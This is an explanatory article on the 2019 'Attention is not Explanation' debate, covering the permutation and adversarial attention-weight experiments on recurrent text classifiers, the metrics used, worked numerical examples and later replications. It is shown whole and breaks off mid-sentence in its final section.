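# Permuted and adversarial attention experiments and the model-consistency reply

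## Attention in a recurrent text classifier and the claim under test

Attention is a component of neural networks that gives every part of an input a weight and passes the weighted average to the layer that makes the prediction. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it for machine translation in 2014, and within a few years it was nearly standard in natural language processing. The weights are easy to print next to the words of a text, and many researchers did so to show why a model had made a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights can explain predictions. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, which read a text in order, and concluded that the weights largely fail to do so. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the most striking of these tests had detached the weights from the model that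 computes them.

### From words to a prediction

Both papers use nearly the same small classifier. It takes a text of T tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever that token occurs. Jain and Wallace's text classifiers use embeddings of 300 numbers.

An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden states. In the main experiments, the encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the text one position at a time, combining each new embedding with a running memory of what came before. A BiLSTM makes one pass from left to right and another from right to left, then joins the results at each position t into a vector h_t, the hidden state. Although h_t belongs to word t, it can carry information from any other word in the text, and much of the later dispute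 depends on this.

The attention mechanism gives each hidden state a score. Jain and Wallace report mostly on the additive scoring function:

s_t = vᵀ tanh(W₁h_t + W₂Q)

The model learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v. The tanh function maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. Q is a query, such as the encoded question in a question-answering task. A sentiment classifier has no second text, so the score is in effect a function of h_t alone. Jain and Wallace also tried a scaled dot product, which multiplies h_t by Q and divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and got broadly comparable results.

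A softmax function converts the scores into attention weights:

α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The weights are never negative and they sum to 1, so together they form a distribution over the T positions. The model uses them to average the hidden states, and an output layer with parameters θ turns the average into a prediction:

h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t,  ŷ = σ(θ · h_α)

For a two-class task, σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z, called the logit, to a probability between 0 and 1. With the attention weights fixed, the logit is linear in the hidden states, so applying the output layer to each hidden state and then averaging gives the same logit as averaging first. The token score of position t is θ · h_t. The logit is the attention-weighted average of the token scores, plus a constant bias if the output layer has one.

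For example, suppose the text is "tedious overlong film" and the scoring function returns 1.95, 0.69 and 0 for its three words. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the token scores are −4, −3 and −1, the logit is 0.7 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−1) = −3.5, and the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.029 that the review is positive.

Training adjusts all of these parts at once, from the labels alone. Nobody tells the model which words deserve a high weight.

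### Heatmaps, and two senses of "explanation"

A heatmap shows the text with each word shaded in proportion to the attention weight at its position. Jain and Wallace open with a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". Their BiLSTM gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap suggests that *waste* was largely responsible. But they also found different weights, centred on *was*, that left the output at 0.01.

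This reading of heatmaps is understandable because the weights come from inside the model and are used to calculate its output. They also sum to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility, and they often fall on words that a person would have picked. Jain and Wallace cite several papers that present attention as a source of interpretability, and admit in a footnote that one of the two had done so himself. The revised version of their paper adds to the list a 2018 study on assigning medical codes to clinical text that Wiegreffe co-authored.

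The heatmap assigns the weight α_t to the word at position t, but α_t multiplies the hidden state h_t, which can also contain information from other words. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter's plain-language account of their work, gives the example of a vector at the word "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". A high weight on that vector would not show that "movie" alone was important.

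Whether such a picture counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a faithful explanation or a plausible one. A faithful explanation reflects how the model actually reached its prediction, even if people find it odd or unsatisfying. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it describes the model's computation correctly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* makes the same distinction and notes that an explanation can have either property without the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a system that forecasts rain because the god of thunder is angry. If the system really relies on that belief, the explanation is faithful, though implausible, and the system's designer badly needs to know about it.

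Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights should meet two requirements if they explain predictions faithfully. The weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters, and replacing them with different weights should change the prediction correspondingly, since otherwise the replacements would be as good an explanation as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter call these requirements consistency and exclusivity. Jain and Wallace tested exclusivity by shuffling the weights and by searching for very different ones. In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter object to what Jain and Wallace inferred from the results.

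### Measuring change in predictions and in attention

These tests need one measure for how far a prediction moves and another for how far an attention distribution moves. For predictions, both papers use the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two outputs:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σ_i |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

For attention they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(a‖b) = Σ_t a_t ln(a_t / b_t), which is zero when the distributions a and b are identical and grows as b gives little weight to positions where a gives much. KL depends on the order of its two arguments and has no upper limit. JSD removes both inconveniences by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = (a + b)/2:

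JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m)

The maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2, about 0.693, regardless of text length. Two distributions a and b reach it when no position has weight in both. Their average m is then a/2 wherever a has weight and b/2 wherever b has weight, so every logarithm equals ln 2.

Exchanging the first and last weights in the "tedious overlong film" example changes (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The average of the two distributions is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Each KL term is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), so the JSD is also about 0.253, a little over a third of the maximum. (The KL divergence taken directly between the two distributions is 1.17.) With the token scores unchanged, the logit rises from −3.5 to −1.7 and the probability of "positive" rises from 0.029 to 0.154. The probability of "negative" falls by the same amount, so the TVD, which is half the sum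 of the two absolute changes, is 0.125.

A classifier with a single sigmoid output produces only the probability of the positive class. With that one number, the sum in the printed formula has a single term, which the factor ½ halves. The TVD in the example becomes 0.063, and no two predictions can be more than 0.5 apart. Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, reused Wiegreffe and Pinter's implementations of the metrics and give this range of 0 to 0.5 for their binary classifiers. Jain and Wallace specify a sigmoid for binary tasks, while Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the output of their equivalent model as a softmax, which would normally mean two numbers and a maximum of 1. A published TVD of 0.01 could therefore stand for a shift of one percentage point in probability or of two. Converting a published TVD into a change in probability requires knowing how many outputs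 enter the sum, which can be checked in the code both teams released.

F1 measures a classifier's performance as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts labeled positive that really are positive) and recall (the share of positive texts that the model labels positive). A perfect classifier scores 1. F1 is more informative than accuracy when one class is rare. In the diabetes data below, a classifier that labeled every text negative would be right about 80% of the time but have an F1 of 0.

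### The datasets

Six binary classification tasks appear in both papers. The average lengths in tokens and the BiLSTM F1 scores are from Jain and Wallace.

| Dataset | Class 0 / class 1 | Average length | Test texts (0 / 1) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | negative / positive sentence | 19 | 863 / 862 | 0.81 |
| AG News | world / business article | 36 | 1,900 / 1,900 | 0.96 |
| 20 Newsgroups | baseball / hockey post | 115 | 151 / 183 | 0.94 |
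| IMDb | negative / positive film review | 179 | 2,184 / 2,172 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | no diabetes code / diabetes code | 1,858 | 1,295 / 319 | 0.79 |
| Anemia | acute / chronic anemia | 2,188 | 460 / 802 | 0.92 |

SST is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose sentences are rated from 1 to 5. Jain and Wallace dropped the neutral sentences and merged the rest into two classes. The two medical tasks use hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a collection of electronic health records. For Diabetes, the model must decide whether a summary carries the billing code for the disease. For Anemia, every patient has the condition and the model must identify which type. Besides differing in length, the texts differ in how the evidence is distributed. Diabetes is a detection task, in which a few words can establish that a patient has the disease, whereas the verdict in a film review tends to be spread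 over many words.

Jain and Wallace also ran their tests on tweets about adverse drug reactions, on question answering and on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept to binary classification and left out the tweets, some of which were no longer on Twitter. Their retrained BiLSTMs came within about 0.02 of the reported F1 on all six datasets, so the two papers tested models of similar quality.

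### The correlation test

To test the first of their two properties, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two measures of word importance. The first is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a word's input when the attention weights are held fixed. The second, leave-one-out, is the TVD between the predictions with and without the word. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by importance, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed orders. On negative SST sentences, the mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.40 for the BiLSTM and 0.69 for an averaging encoder, in which each hidden state depends only on its own word. Leaving ties aside, this means the two rankings agree on about 70% of word pairs for the BiLSTM and 85% for the averaging encoder. Among the binary tasks, the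 BiLSTM's τ was lowest on 20 Newsgroups, at 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. The two importance measures generally agreed with each other better than either did with BiLSTM attention, which is evidence against noise from unimportant words as the explanation for the low figures. Jain and Wallace suspected that the cause was the encoder, which mixes information from different words before attention is applied, whereas a heatmap presents each weight as if it applied to a single word.

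Wiegreffe and Pinter call these experiments "convincing" and do not challenge them. A replication by Neely and Schouten (2020), *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, qualifies them somewhat. They first obtained correlations a little lower than the original ones on SST and IMDb. They then trained models with sparse attention, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and compared only the words with nonzero weights. On negative SST sentences, the mean τ with gradients rose to 0.82 with additive scoring, though it varied widely between texts, and stayed at 0.26 with dot-product scoring. A heatmap may therefore be right about the few words it shades darkest even when its full ranking is poor, but not reliably. Neely and colleagues later asked, in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, whether any one explanation method can serve as the standard for another. Jain and Wallace had also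 declined to treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth.

### The exchange in 2019

Jain and Wallace posted their paper as a preprint in February 2019 and presented it at the NAACL conference in Minneapolis in early June. Pinter published a first version of the counter-argument on Medium, and Jain and Wallace took an active part in the online discussion that followed. After the conference, they uploaded a revised version that addressed some of the post's points. In it, they describe the two expected properties as properties of a *faithful* explanation, rather than just an "explanation", and limit a central warning to models based on recurrent networks. They also updated the correlation figures, which for negative SST sentences changed from 0.34 and 0.61 to 0.40 and 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to the revised version and built their experiments on the code that Jain and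 Wallace had released. They published their reply in November 2019 at EMNLP-IJCNLP in Hong Kong.

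## Shuffling the attention weights

The easiest way to test exclusivity, the requirement that different weights should change the prediction, is to shuffle the weights the model has computed for a text. The word with the largest weight then usually receives another word's weight, so the heatmap highlights different words. Jain and Wallace did this and measured how much the predictions changed.

### The procedure

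Their Algorithm 2 processes one text as follows:

1. The encoder computes the hidden states, the attention mechanism computes the weights, and the output layer computes the original prediction.
2. A random permutation reassigns the T weights to the T positions.
3. The output layer computes a new prediction from the same hidden states and the shuffled weights.
4. The TVD between the new prediction and the original one is the change for this shuffle.
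5. Steps 2 to 4 run 100 times, and the median of the 100 changes is the result for the text.

The hidden states never change, because the encoder processes the text only once, in its normal order. Each hidden state still contains information from other words. Shuffling the words would be a different experiment, because a BiLSTM would compute new hidden states for the scrambled text. The attention mechanism is also not used after step 1, so there is no guarantee that the model could compute the shuffled weights itself, which is where Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection starts.

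The text "tedious overlong film" has only six possible orders of its weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the token scores −4, −3 and −1 fixed, they give these results:

| Weights on "tedious", "overlong", "film" | Logit | Probability of "positive" | TVD from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (original) | −3.5 | 0.029 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | −3.3 | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | −3.0 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
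| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | −2.7 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | −1.8 | 0.142 | 0.113 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | −1.7 | 0.154 | 0.125 |

Each row is equally likely, so about half of the shuffles change the prediction by 0.018 or less and the other half by 0.034 or more. The median of 100 shuffles will usually be one of those two values. An average SST sentence of 19 tokens has about 10¹⁷ possible orders, but 100 shuffles are enough for a fairly steady median. About 95% of the time, it will lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the changes that all possible shuffles would produce.

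### Why the largest weight matters

Jain and Wallace plot the median change for each text against the largest weight in its original attention distribution. The horizontal axis shows the median change, from 0 to 1. The vertical axis groups the texts by largest weight: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and above 0.75. Within each group, curves colored by predicted class show the distribution of median changes.

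A small change after shuffling means little if the largest weight is also small. If a model spreads its attention evenly over T positions, every weight is 1/T, and shuffling them changes nothing.

Suppose one word in a 19-token sentence has a weight of 0.9. A shuffle leaves that weight in place about once in 19 times and otherwise moves it to another position, whose hidden state then makes up 90% of the average that reaches the output layer. If the prediction hardly changes when the weight moves, it did not depend on the weight being at the original word's position, although a reader of the original heatmap would have concluded that it depended on that word. Texts with a large top weight and a small median change in prediction are therefore the evidence against reading heatmaps as explanations.

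### Results by dataset and encoder

Jain and Wallace found many such texts. One is the film review with the phrase "what a waste of time", for which the median change was 0.006. They present the results only as plots, however, with no table of median changes and no count of the texts in each group. The version in the conference proceedings has eight panels:

| Task | Encoders shown |
|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | BiLSTM, convolutional |
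| Diabetes (medical code) | BiLSTM, convolutional |
| SNLI (natural language inference) | BiLSTM, convolutional |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | BiLSTM |
| bAbI task 1 (questions about very short stories) | BiLSTM |

Jain and Wallace put the plots for the other datasets and encoders on a companion website. The convolutional encoder computes each hidden state from a window of at most seven words, so it mixes information from different words much less widely than a BiLSTM can. Jain and Wallace do not discuss how the plots for the convolutional encoder differ from those for the BiLSTM. In the revised paper, they say that attention also behaves better with the averaging encoder when they change the weights, but they give no figure for the difference under shuffling.

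The two versions of the paper also describe the overall result differently. According to the proceedings version, alternative attention distributions "often have no effect on model output". The revised version changes this to "often have modest effects". Both statements cover the shuffled weights and those Jain and Wallace found by search. The weaker wording is safer because the plots support the claim that many predictions survive shuffling but don't show the exact share of texts.

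### Two exceptions

Shuffling does cause large changes in the Diabetes task when the model predicts that the patient has the disease. Jain and Wallace suspect that the predicted probability drops when the few words that reliably signal diabetes get too little attention. This is likely because the summaries are long. If ten of the 1,858 hidden states in an average summary carried evidence of diabetes, a shuffle would put the largest weight on one of them about once in 186 times. In a summary without such evidence, the weight would move from one uninformative position to another and the prediction would stay negative. The large changes in the positive cases also suggest that the BiLSTM had not copied the evidence into most of the other hidden states, because shuffling would have made little difference if it had.

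The correlation test does not distinguish these cases. In the revised paper, the mean Kendall's τ between attention and gradients is 0.38 for positive Diabetes cases and 0.47 for negative ones. Since τ counts every pair of words equally, the many unimportant words in a long summary can outweigh the few that determine the prediction.

In a footnote, Wiegreffe and Pinter point out another exception, question answering on CNN news articles, where the predictions are quite hard to change by random shuffling. The model reads an article in which codes replace the names of people, places and organizations, then chooses the code that fills a gap in a question. The articles average 761 tokens. Jain and Wallace's plot shows that shuffling has little effect on these predictions, but they do not comment on it and describe Diabetes as the exception to the rule.

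Wiegreffe and Pinter call this the most open-ended of the tasks and contrast it with binary classification, where the model only has to produce one number. To pick the right name from many, the output layer probably needs most of the weight on positions with information about that name, and a random shuffle will rarely put it there. Part of the contrast may come from the measure, though. Jain and Wallace note that when a model has many possible outputs, small changes in each can add up to a comparatively large TVD. If they computed TVD from the single sigmoid output in the binary tasks, its maximum there was also 0.5, compared with 1 for question answering.

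### What the median can hide

A median of 0.006 means that about half of the shuffles changed the prediction by no more than that amount, but the rest could have changed it by any larger amount. In the "tedious overlong film" example, a third of the possible orders change the probability by more than 0.11, but the median is likely to be 0.018 or 0.034. In principle, 49 of the 100 shuffles could reverse a prediction without affecting the median.

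Shuffling is also a poor way to find a single influential word. Suppose a positive film review of 179 tokens contains one harsh word whose hidden state would make the prediction negative if it received the largest weight. The chance that at least one of 100 shuffles puts the largest weight on that word is about 43%. For a given word in a Diabetes summary of average length, the chance is about 5%. Even if one shuffle did so, a single large change among 100 would have no visible effect on the median. A small median therefore shows that moving the largest weight to most other positions has little effect, but moving it to some positions could still change the prediction completely.

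Every shuffle also keeps the same set of weights. If the original distribution has one weight of 0.9, so does every shuffled version, so the experiment cannot show how the model would respond to more even weights. Algorithm 2 does not record how far each shuffle moves the attention distribution, which can vary greatly between shuffles of the same weights, as the second and last rows of the table above show.

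TVD also does not measure whether the model's decision changed. A shift in probability from 0.45 to 0.55 reverses the decision, while a shift from 0.55 to 0.95 is four times as large but does not. The smaller shift may matter more to someone who wants to know why a model chose one class over another.

### What a small change means

Jain and Wallace say their experiments with alternative weights measure "the degree to which a particular (attention) heat map uniquely induces an output". Shuffling tests whether the output depends on which position gets which weight when the hidden states are fixed, which is separate from how important the words themselves are. A BiLSTM may have copied information from "waste" into the hidden states of many other words. Moving the weight away from "waste" would then change the output little, even if the model would have made a different prediction without that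 word in the text. Leave-one-out tests a word's importance more directly because the encoder processes the text again without the word.

Shuffling can also change the prediction only slightly because the text repeats its evidence. In a review that is negative throughout, most positions may support the same verdict, whether or not the encoder has mixed them. The shuffling test cannot distinguish repeated evidence from mixing by the encoder. In both cases, a heatmap that singles out one word misrepresents how much the prediction depended on the weight at that position.

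### Removing weights instead of shuffling them

At about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran a different test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. As in the shuffling test, the hidden states stayed fixed. Shuffling keeps every weight and can move the largest one to any position, whereas zeroing removes a position from the average and divides its weight among the others in proportion to their existing weights. In the "tedious overlong film" example, removing the weight of 0.7 leaves about 0.67 on "overlong" and 0.33 on "film". The probability of "positive" rises from 0.029 to 0.088, and the decision does not change. Serrano and Smith used classifiers with five or ten classes, trained on questions from Yahoo Answers and on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and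 Yelp. Some had a recurrent encoder, some a convolutional encoder and some no encoder. For networks with a single attention layer over the words, the table gives the percentage of test texts whose decision changed when Serrano and Smith removed the largest weight or a randomly chosen other weight.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder: largest / random | No encoder: largest / random |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.3 / 0.6 | 6.5 / 1.8 |
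| IMDB | 14.6 / 0.2 | 27.9 / 0.6 |
| Amazon | 7.9 / 1.1 | 27.3 / 4.1 |
| Yelp | 8.3 / 0.6 | 15.5 / 2.7 |

The largest weight thus mattered much more than a random one, but with a recurrent encoder, removing it left at least 85% of decisions unchanged. Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another until the decision changed, either starting with the largest or going in order of their gradients (how strongly the output responds to each weight). In every model with an encoder, the texts in which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those in which the size order did by at least 1.6 to 1. With a recurrent encoder, they often had to remove a large share of the weights. They had to remove fewer with a convolutional encoder, and fewer still with no encoder. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many hidden states, and suggest that this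 may partly explain why Jain and Wallace's predictions changed so little.

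## Searching for the most different attention that keeps the prediction

A random shuffle can easily miss a distribution that highlights quite different words and still gives the same prediction. Jain and Wallace therefore also searched for such distributions directly. They ran a separate search for each text, looking for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left the prediction almost unchanged. They call the results adversarial attention distributions.

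### The optimization problem

The search needs a definition of "almost unchanged". Jain and Wallace set a limit ε on the TVD between the new prediction and the original one. The limit is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes in many outputs add up. For a text x with original weights α̂, they look for k new distributions α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ that solve this problem:

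maximize f = Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k−1)) · Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

Here ŷ(x, α) is the model's output when it averages the hidden states of x with the weights α. As with shuffling, the hidden states and the output layer stay fixed. The first sum rewards distance from the original weights. The second rewards distance between the new distributions, so that the search does not return the same distribution k times.

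The objective gives much more weight to distance from the original attention than to variety among the new distributions. Each new distribution can add at most 0.69 to the first sum. The second sum covers k(k−1)/2 pairs of new distributions and is divided by k(k−1), so it equals half of their average JSD and cannot exceed 0.35. Jain and Wallace do not state k in the paper, but with k = 5, for example, the two maxima would be 3.47 and 0.35.

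In practice, Jain and Wallace replace the strict limit with a penalty. They add up how far each prediction exceeds ε, counting zero for predictions within the limit, and multiply the sum by λ/k, with λ = 500. The paper prints a plus sign before this penalty. It must mean a minus sign, because a plus sign in a maximization would reward the search for changing the predictions as much as possible. The intended objective is:

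maximize f − (500/k) · Σ_i max(0, TVD(ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α̂)) − ε)

With a single distribution, exceeding the limit by 0.002 adds a penalty of 1.0, more than the maximum of 0.69 that the distribution could gain by moving away from the original. Dividing by k makes the penalty milder when the search looks for many distributions at once, so with k = 10, the same excess in one of them adds a penalty of only 0.1.

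Adam, a common optimizer for training neural networks, performs the maximization. It adjusts the k distributions in many small steps, each intended to raise the objective, while the model's learned parameters stay fixed.

Jain and Wallace then compute the prediction for each distribution, discard the distributions that change the prediction by more than ε, and record the largest JSD among the rest, which they call the ε-max JSD. If no distribution stays within the limit, the ε-max JSD is zero. They suggest using it to measure how reliably attention explains a particular prediction, since it shows how different the heatmap could have been with practically the same output.

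A high ε-max JSD proves that a very different distribution exists, but a low one is weaker evidence that none does. JSD is a convex function of the weights, so it can have several separate peaks within the allowed region, and an optimizer that climbs in small steps can stop at one of the lower ones. Searching for several distributions at once improves the chance of finding the highest peak but doesn't guarantee it.

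### A search on three words

The text "tedious overlong film" is short enough to solve exactly. Its original weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probability of "positive" is 0.029. If ε allows that probability to change by 0.01, the logit must stay between −3.93 and −3.20. Of the five other orders of the weights, only the one that swaps 0.2 and 0.1 keeps the logit in this range. Its JSD from the original is 0.017, and the heatmap would look almost the same.

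The search can choose any weights. If it puts 0.2 on "tedious", 0.8 on "overlong" and nothing on "film", the logit is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × (−3) = −3.2 and the probability is 0.039, just inside the limit. The JSD is 0.20, and no other distribution within the limit has a JSD above 0.21. The heatmap would now show "overlong" as the main reason for the negative prediction.

In a binary classifier, the most different attention within the TVD limit always puts all its weight on one or two words, however long the text is. The logit is a weighted average of the token scores, so the limit restricts only that average. JSD is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, and at every corner the weight falls on at most two positions. Adam may only come close to such a corner.

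The result also depends on how many outputs the TVD includes. If the formula halves the change in a single sigmoid output, ε = 0.01 allows the probability to change by 0.02. The search could then put all the weight on "overlong", which would give a probability of 0.047 and about double the JSD, to 0.42. The caption to Jain and Wallace's histograms gives the condition as a plain absolute difference between the outputs, which favors the stricter limit of 0.01.

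### "Waste" and "was"

Jain and Wallace's paper opens by illustrating the method with a real film review. After 15 minutes, the reviewer wondered whether to leave, sleep or keep watching in case something worthwhile happened, then stayed to the end and called the film a waste of time.

The original attention was highest on "waste" and the alternative was highest on "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Someone who saw only the original heatmap would think the model had recognized a harsh verdict, while someone who saw only the alternative would think it had reacted to a word with no bearing on the film's quality. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so it is misleading to explain it by highlighting the words with the most attention. For this review, the attention weights also correlate only weakly with the gradients (Kendall's τ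 of 0.29).

The example shows that the output layer can produce the same prediction when the average consists largely of the hidden state at "was", not that the word itself influenced the prediction. "Was" occurs twice in the review, both times before "waste", so the encoder's right-to-left pass has already processed "waste" when it reaches either position.

An appendix to the paper contains eight more pairs of heatmaps, each from a different dataset. The change in the prediction ranges from 0.001, for a newsgroup post about baserunning, to 0.006, for a news item about hybrid cars. Even in the two question-answering examples, the prediction changes by no more than 0.005, a tenth of the limit. In one, the whole story is that John went to the garden and Sandra went to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Both sentences contain the answer, so it is not surprising that more than one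 set of weights leads to it.

### How often the search succeeds

Jain and Wallace plot the ε-max JSD of the test texts as histograms, separately for each predicted class. Many texts have values near the maximum of 0.69. For these, the search put nearly all the attention weight on positions where the model had put almost none, and the prediction stayed within ε of the original. As with shuffling, Jain and Wallace give no averages or exact shares, but they write that they found high values for "a significant number of examples".

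A high JSD does not always mean that two heatmaps contradict each other. Suppose the attention over a 19-word sentence puts a weight of 0.9 on one word and splits the rest equally among the others. Moving the 0.9 to another word gives a JSD of about 0.59. If the original attention was even across all 19 words, putting all the weight on a single word also gives about 0.59. But an even heatmap does not single out any word, so it would not have misled anyone about which word was responsible.

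Jain and Wallace therefore expected that very different alternatives would be harder to find when the model had concentrated its attention on one word. Their plots show only a weak tendency in this direction. In every dataset, there are many texts in which one word has a large weight, yet the search found a very different distribution with practically the same output. They conclude that a heatmap presenting one feature as mainly responsible would be misleading in such cases.

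The upper limit of the JSD may hide part of this tendency in short texts. With even attention over 19 words, no alternative can have a JSD above 0.59, whereas with a weight of 0.9 on one word the maximum is about 0.68. The limit therefore lowers the values for texts with even attention and makes texts with concentrated attention look easier to manipulate. In a film review of 179 tokens, even attention also allows a JSD of about 0.68, so the effect largely disappears.

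Diabetes is again an exception. The ε-max JSD is low when the model predicts that the patient has the disease and high when it predicts no diabetes. Jain and Wallace find this intuitive, since only the positive cases contain the evidence. The large majority of summaries are negative, so the search still succeeds for most of this dataset.

For the positive cases, a failed search is more informative than the large changes under shuffling, because a random shuffle usually misses the positions with evidence, whereas the search can look for them. If many hidden states with little attention could have supported the prediction, Adam would probably have found some of them and moved the weight there. The low values suggest that the model's attention already covered most of the evidence it could have used. If so, the heatmap is a reasonable guide to where that evidence is.

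Neely and Schouten left the adversarial search out of their replication because they thought Wiegreffe and Pinter had examined it sufficiently. They judged the released code functional but poorly documented and hard to follow. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) report verifying the finding on sentiment and newsgroup data, but they also say that optimizing an already trained model's attention for divergence causes a large drop in accuracy.

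Solutions within Jain and Wallace's limit could hardly have that effect, because a change of 0.01 in probability reverses a decision only if the probability was already within 0.01 of 0.5, which is rare in a classifier that is usually confident. Many predictions in the version that Meister and colleagues describe must have changed by more than 0.01. Their result suggests that some changes to the original attention damage the predictions, but it is not evidence against the distributions that Jain and Wallace accepted, all of which passed the check on the output.

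### Jain and Wallace's own caveats

Jain and Wallace suggest judging how likely an attention distribution is to have generated a given output by how close its own output is to that one. By this standard, the adversarial weights found by the search are nearly as likely as the original ones. But the standard ignores the attention mechanism, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge in their discussion that the mechanism's learned parameters may make the adversarial weights unlikely.

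In the three-word example, the scoring function gave "tedious" 1.95 and "overlong" 0.69, a lead of 1.26 for "tedious". To produce weights of 0.2 for "tedious" and 0.8 for "overlong", it would have to score "overlong" 1.39 higher than "tedious". The trained model would never produce these weights for this text, because it always computes the same scores from the same hidden states. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this the main point of their reply. Jain and Wallace maintain that the alternative weights still rule out inferring that the model made its prediction *because* it attended to the text in a specific way.

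Jain and Wallace also concede that the search may uncover other good explanations. A text can contain several pieces of evidence, each sufficient for the prediction, and attention may highlight only one of them. "Overlong" is as much a complaint about the film as "tedious", so a heatmap that highlights it is not obviously wrong. They would want the model to highlight all the evidence, but accept that others may consider one sufficient explanation reasonable. The right view depends on how the explanation is used. One sufficient reason may satisfy a reader who wants to know why a review counts as negative, but it won't satisfy a doctor who wants to check every passage behind a diagnosis.

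The ε-max JSD cannot separate these cases from the misleading ones. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues more generally that one cannot tell whether a distribution with a high JSD is an alternative explanation or an adversarial one without knowing which explanations would be plausible for the dataset. The move from "waste" to "was" could have the same JSD as a move from one harsh phrase to another, and only someone who reads the highlighted words would notice the difference.

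## Why the prediction so often stays the same

A binary classifier reduces a text to one number, and very different attention weights can produce the same number. When the token scores are similar, almost any weights will produce nearly the same number. This follows from elementary algebra, though neither of the two 2019 papers derives it formally. The algebra does not explain why a trained model's token scores would be similar, or why a model might learn attention weights that hardly affect its prediction. Later papers propose several causes, with stronger evidence for some than for others.

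### Many weights, one logit

With u_t for the token score at position t, and without the constant bias, the logit is

z = Σ_t α_t u_t

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, use the same decomposition. They call u_t a polarity score, because its sign shows which class the position supports.

Another set of weights gives exactly the same output if the weights sum to 1 and the weighted average of the token scores equals z. These are two linear conditions on T weights, so the solutions form a set of dimension T − 2. (If all the token scores are equal, the second condition holds automatically and the dimension is T − 1.) The weights must also be nonnegative, but a softmax never returns an exact zero, so the weights can always change slightly in any direction that preserves both conditions. For an average IMDb review of 179 tokens, the set has 177 dimensions.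 Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point informally, noting that such a classifier combines 179 numbers into one and that the success of a separate search on each text is no surprise.

For the three-word text "tedious overlong film", a one-dimensional set of attention weights gives the same logit. If the token scores are −4, −3 and −1, the weights 0.7 − 2c, 0.2 + 3c and 0.1 − c give a logit of −3.5 for every c between about −0.07 and 0.1. When c is 0.1, "tedious" and "overlong" each have a weight of 0.5. When c is about −0.07, "tedious" has a weight of 0.83 and "overlong" has a weight of 0.

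Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove a more general result for transformers, which stack many layers of attention. They call attention weights identifiable if the attention mechanism's output determines them uniquely. When that output depends on d numbers per position in a text of T tokens, the alternative weights form a set of dimension at least T − d − 1. For d = 1, this bound is T − 2, as for the binary classifier. In BERT, the transformer they study, d is 64, so their proof guarantees alternatives only for texts of at least 66 tokens.

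The same count shows that the freedom in the recurrent classifier comes from its output layer. If the hidden states have 256 numbers each, the weighted average of 179 of them will normally determine the weights uniquely. The output layer then discards nearly everything in that average, so many other weights are equivalent. A classifier with C classes discards less, and the dimension falls to T − C. But even with 100 candidate answers, a question about a 761-token CNN article would have 661 dimensions of equivalent weights. The number of dimensions therefore cannot explain why predictions on CNN questions are so much harder to preserve under shuffling.

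A large set of solutions may also contain none that the model could produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises this problem with Brunner and colleagues' proof, which covers the averaging of the vectors but not the earlier step that computes the weights.

### What shuffling does to the logit

A random shuffle assigns each weight to each position equally often, so the average weight at every position is 1/T. The mean logit over all shuffles is therefore ū, the plain average of the token scores. Its variance is

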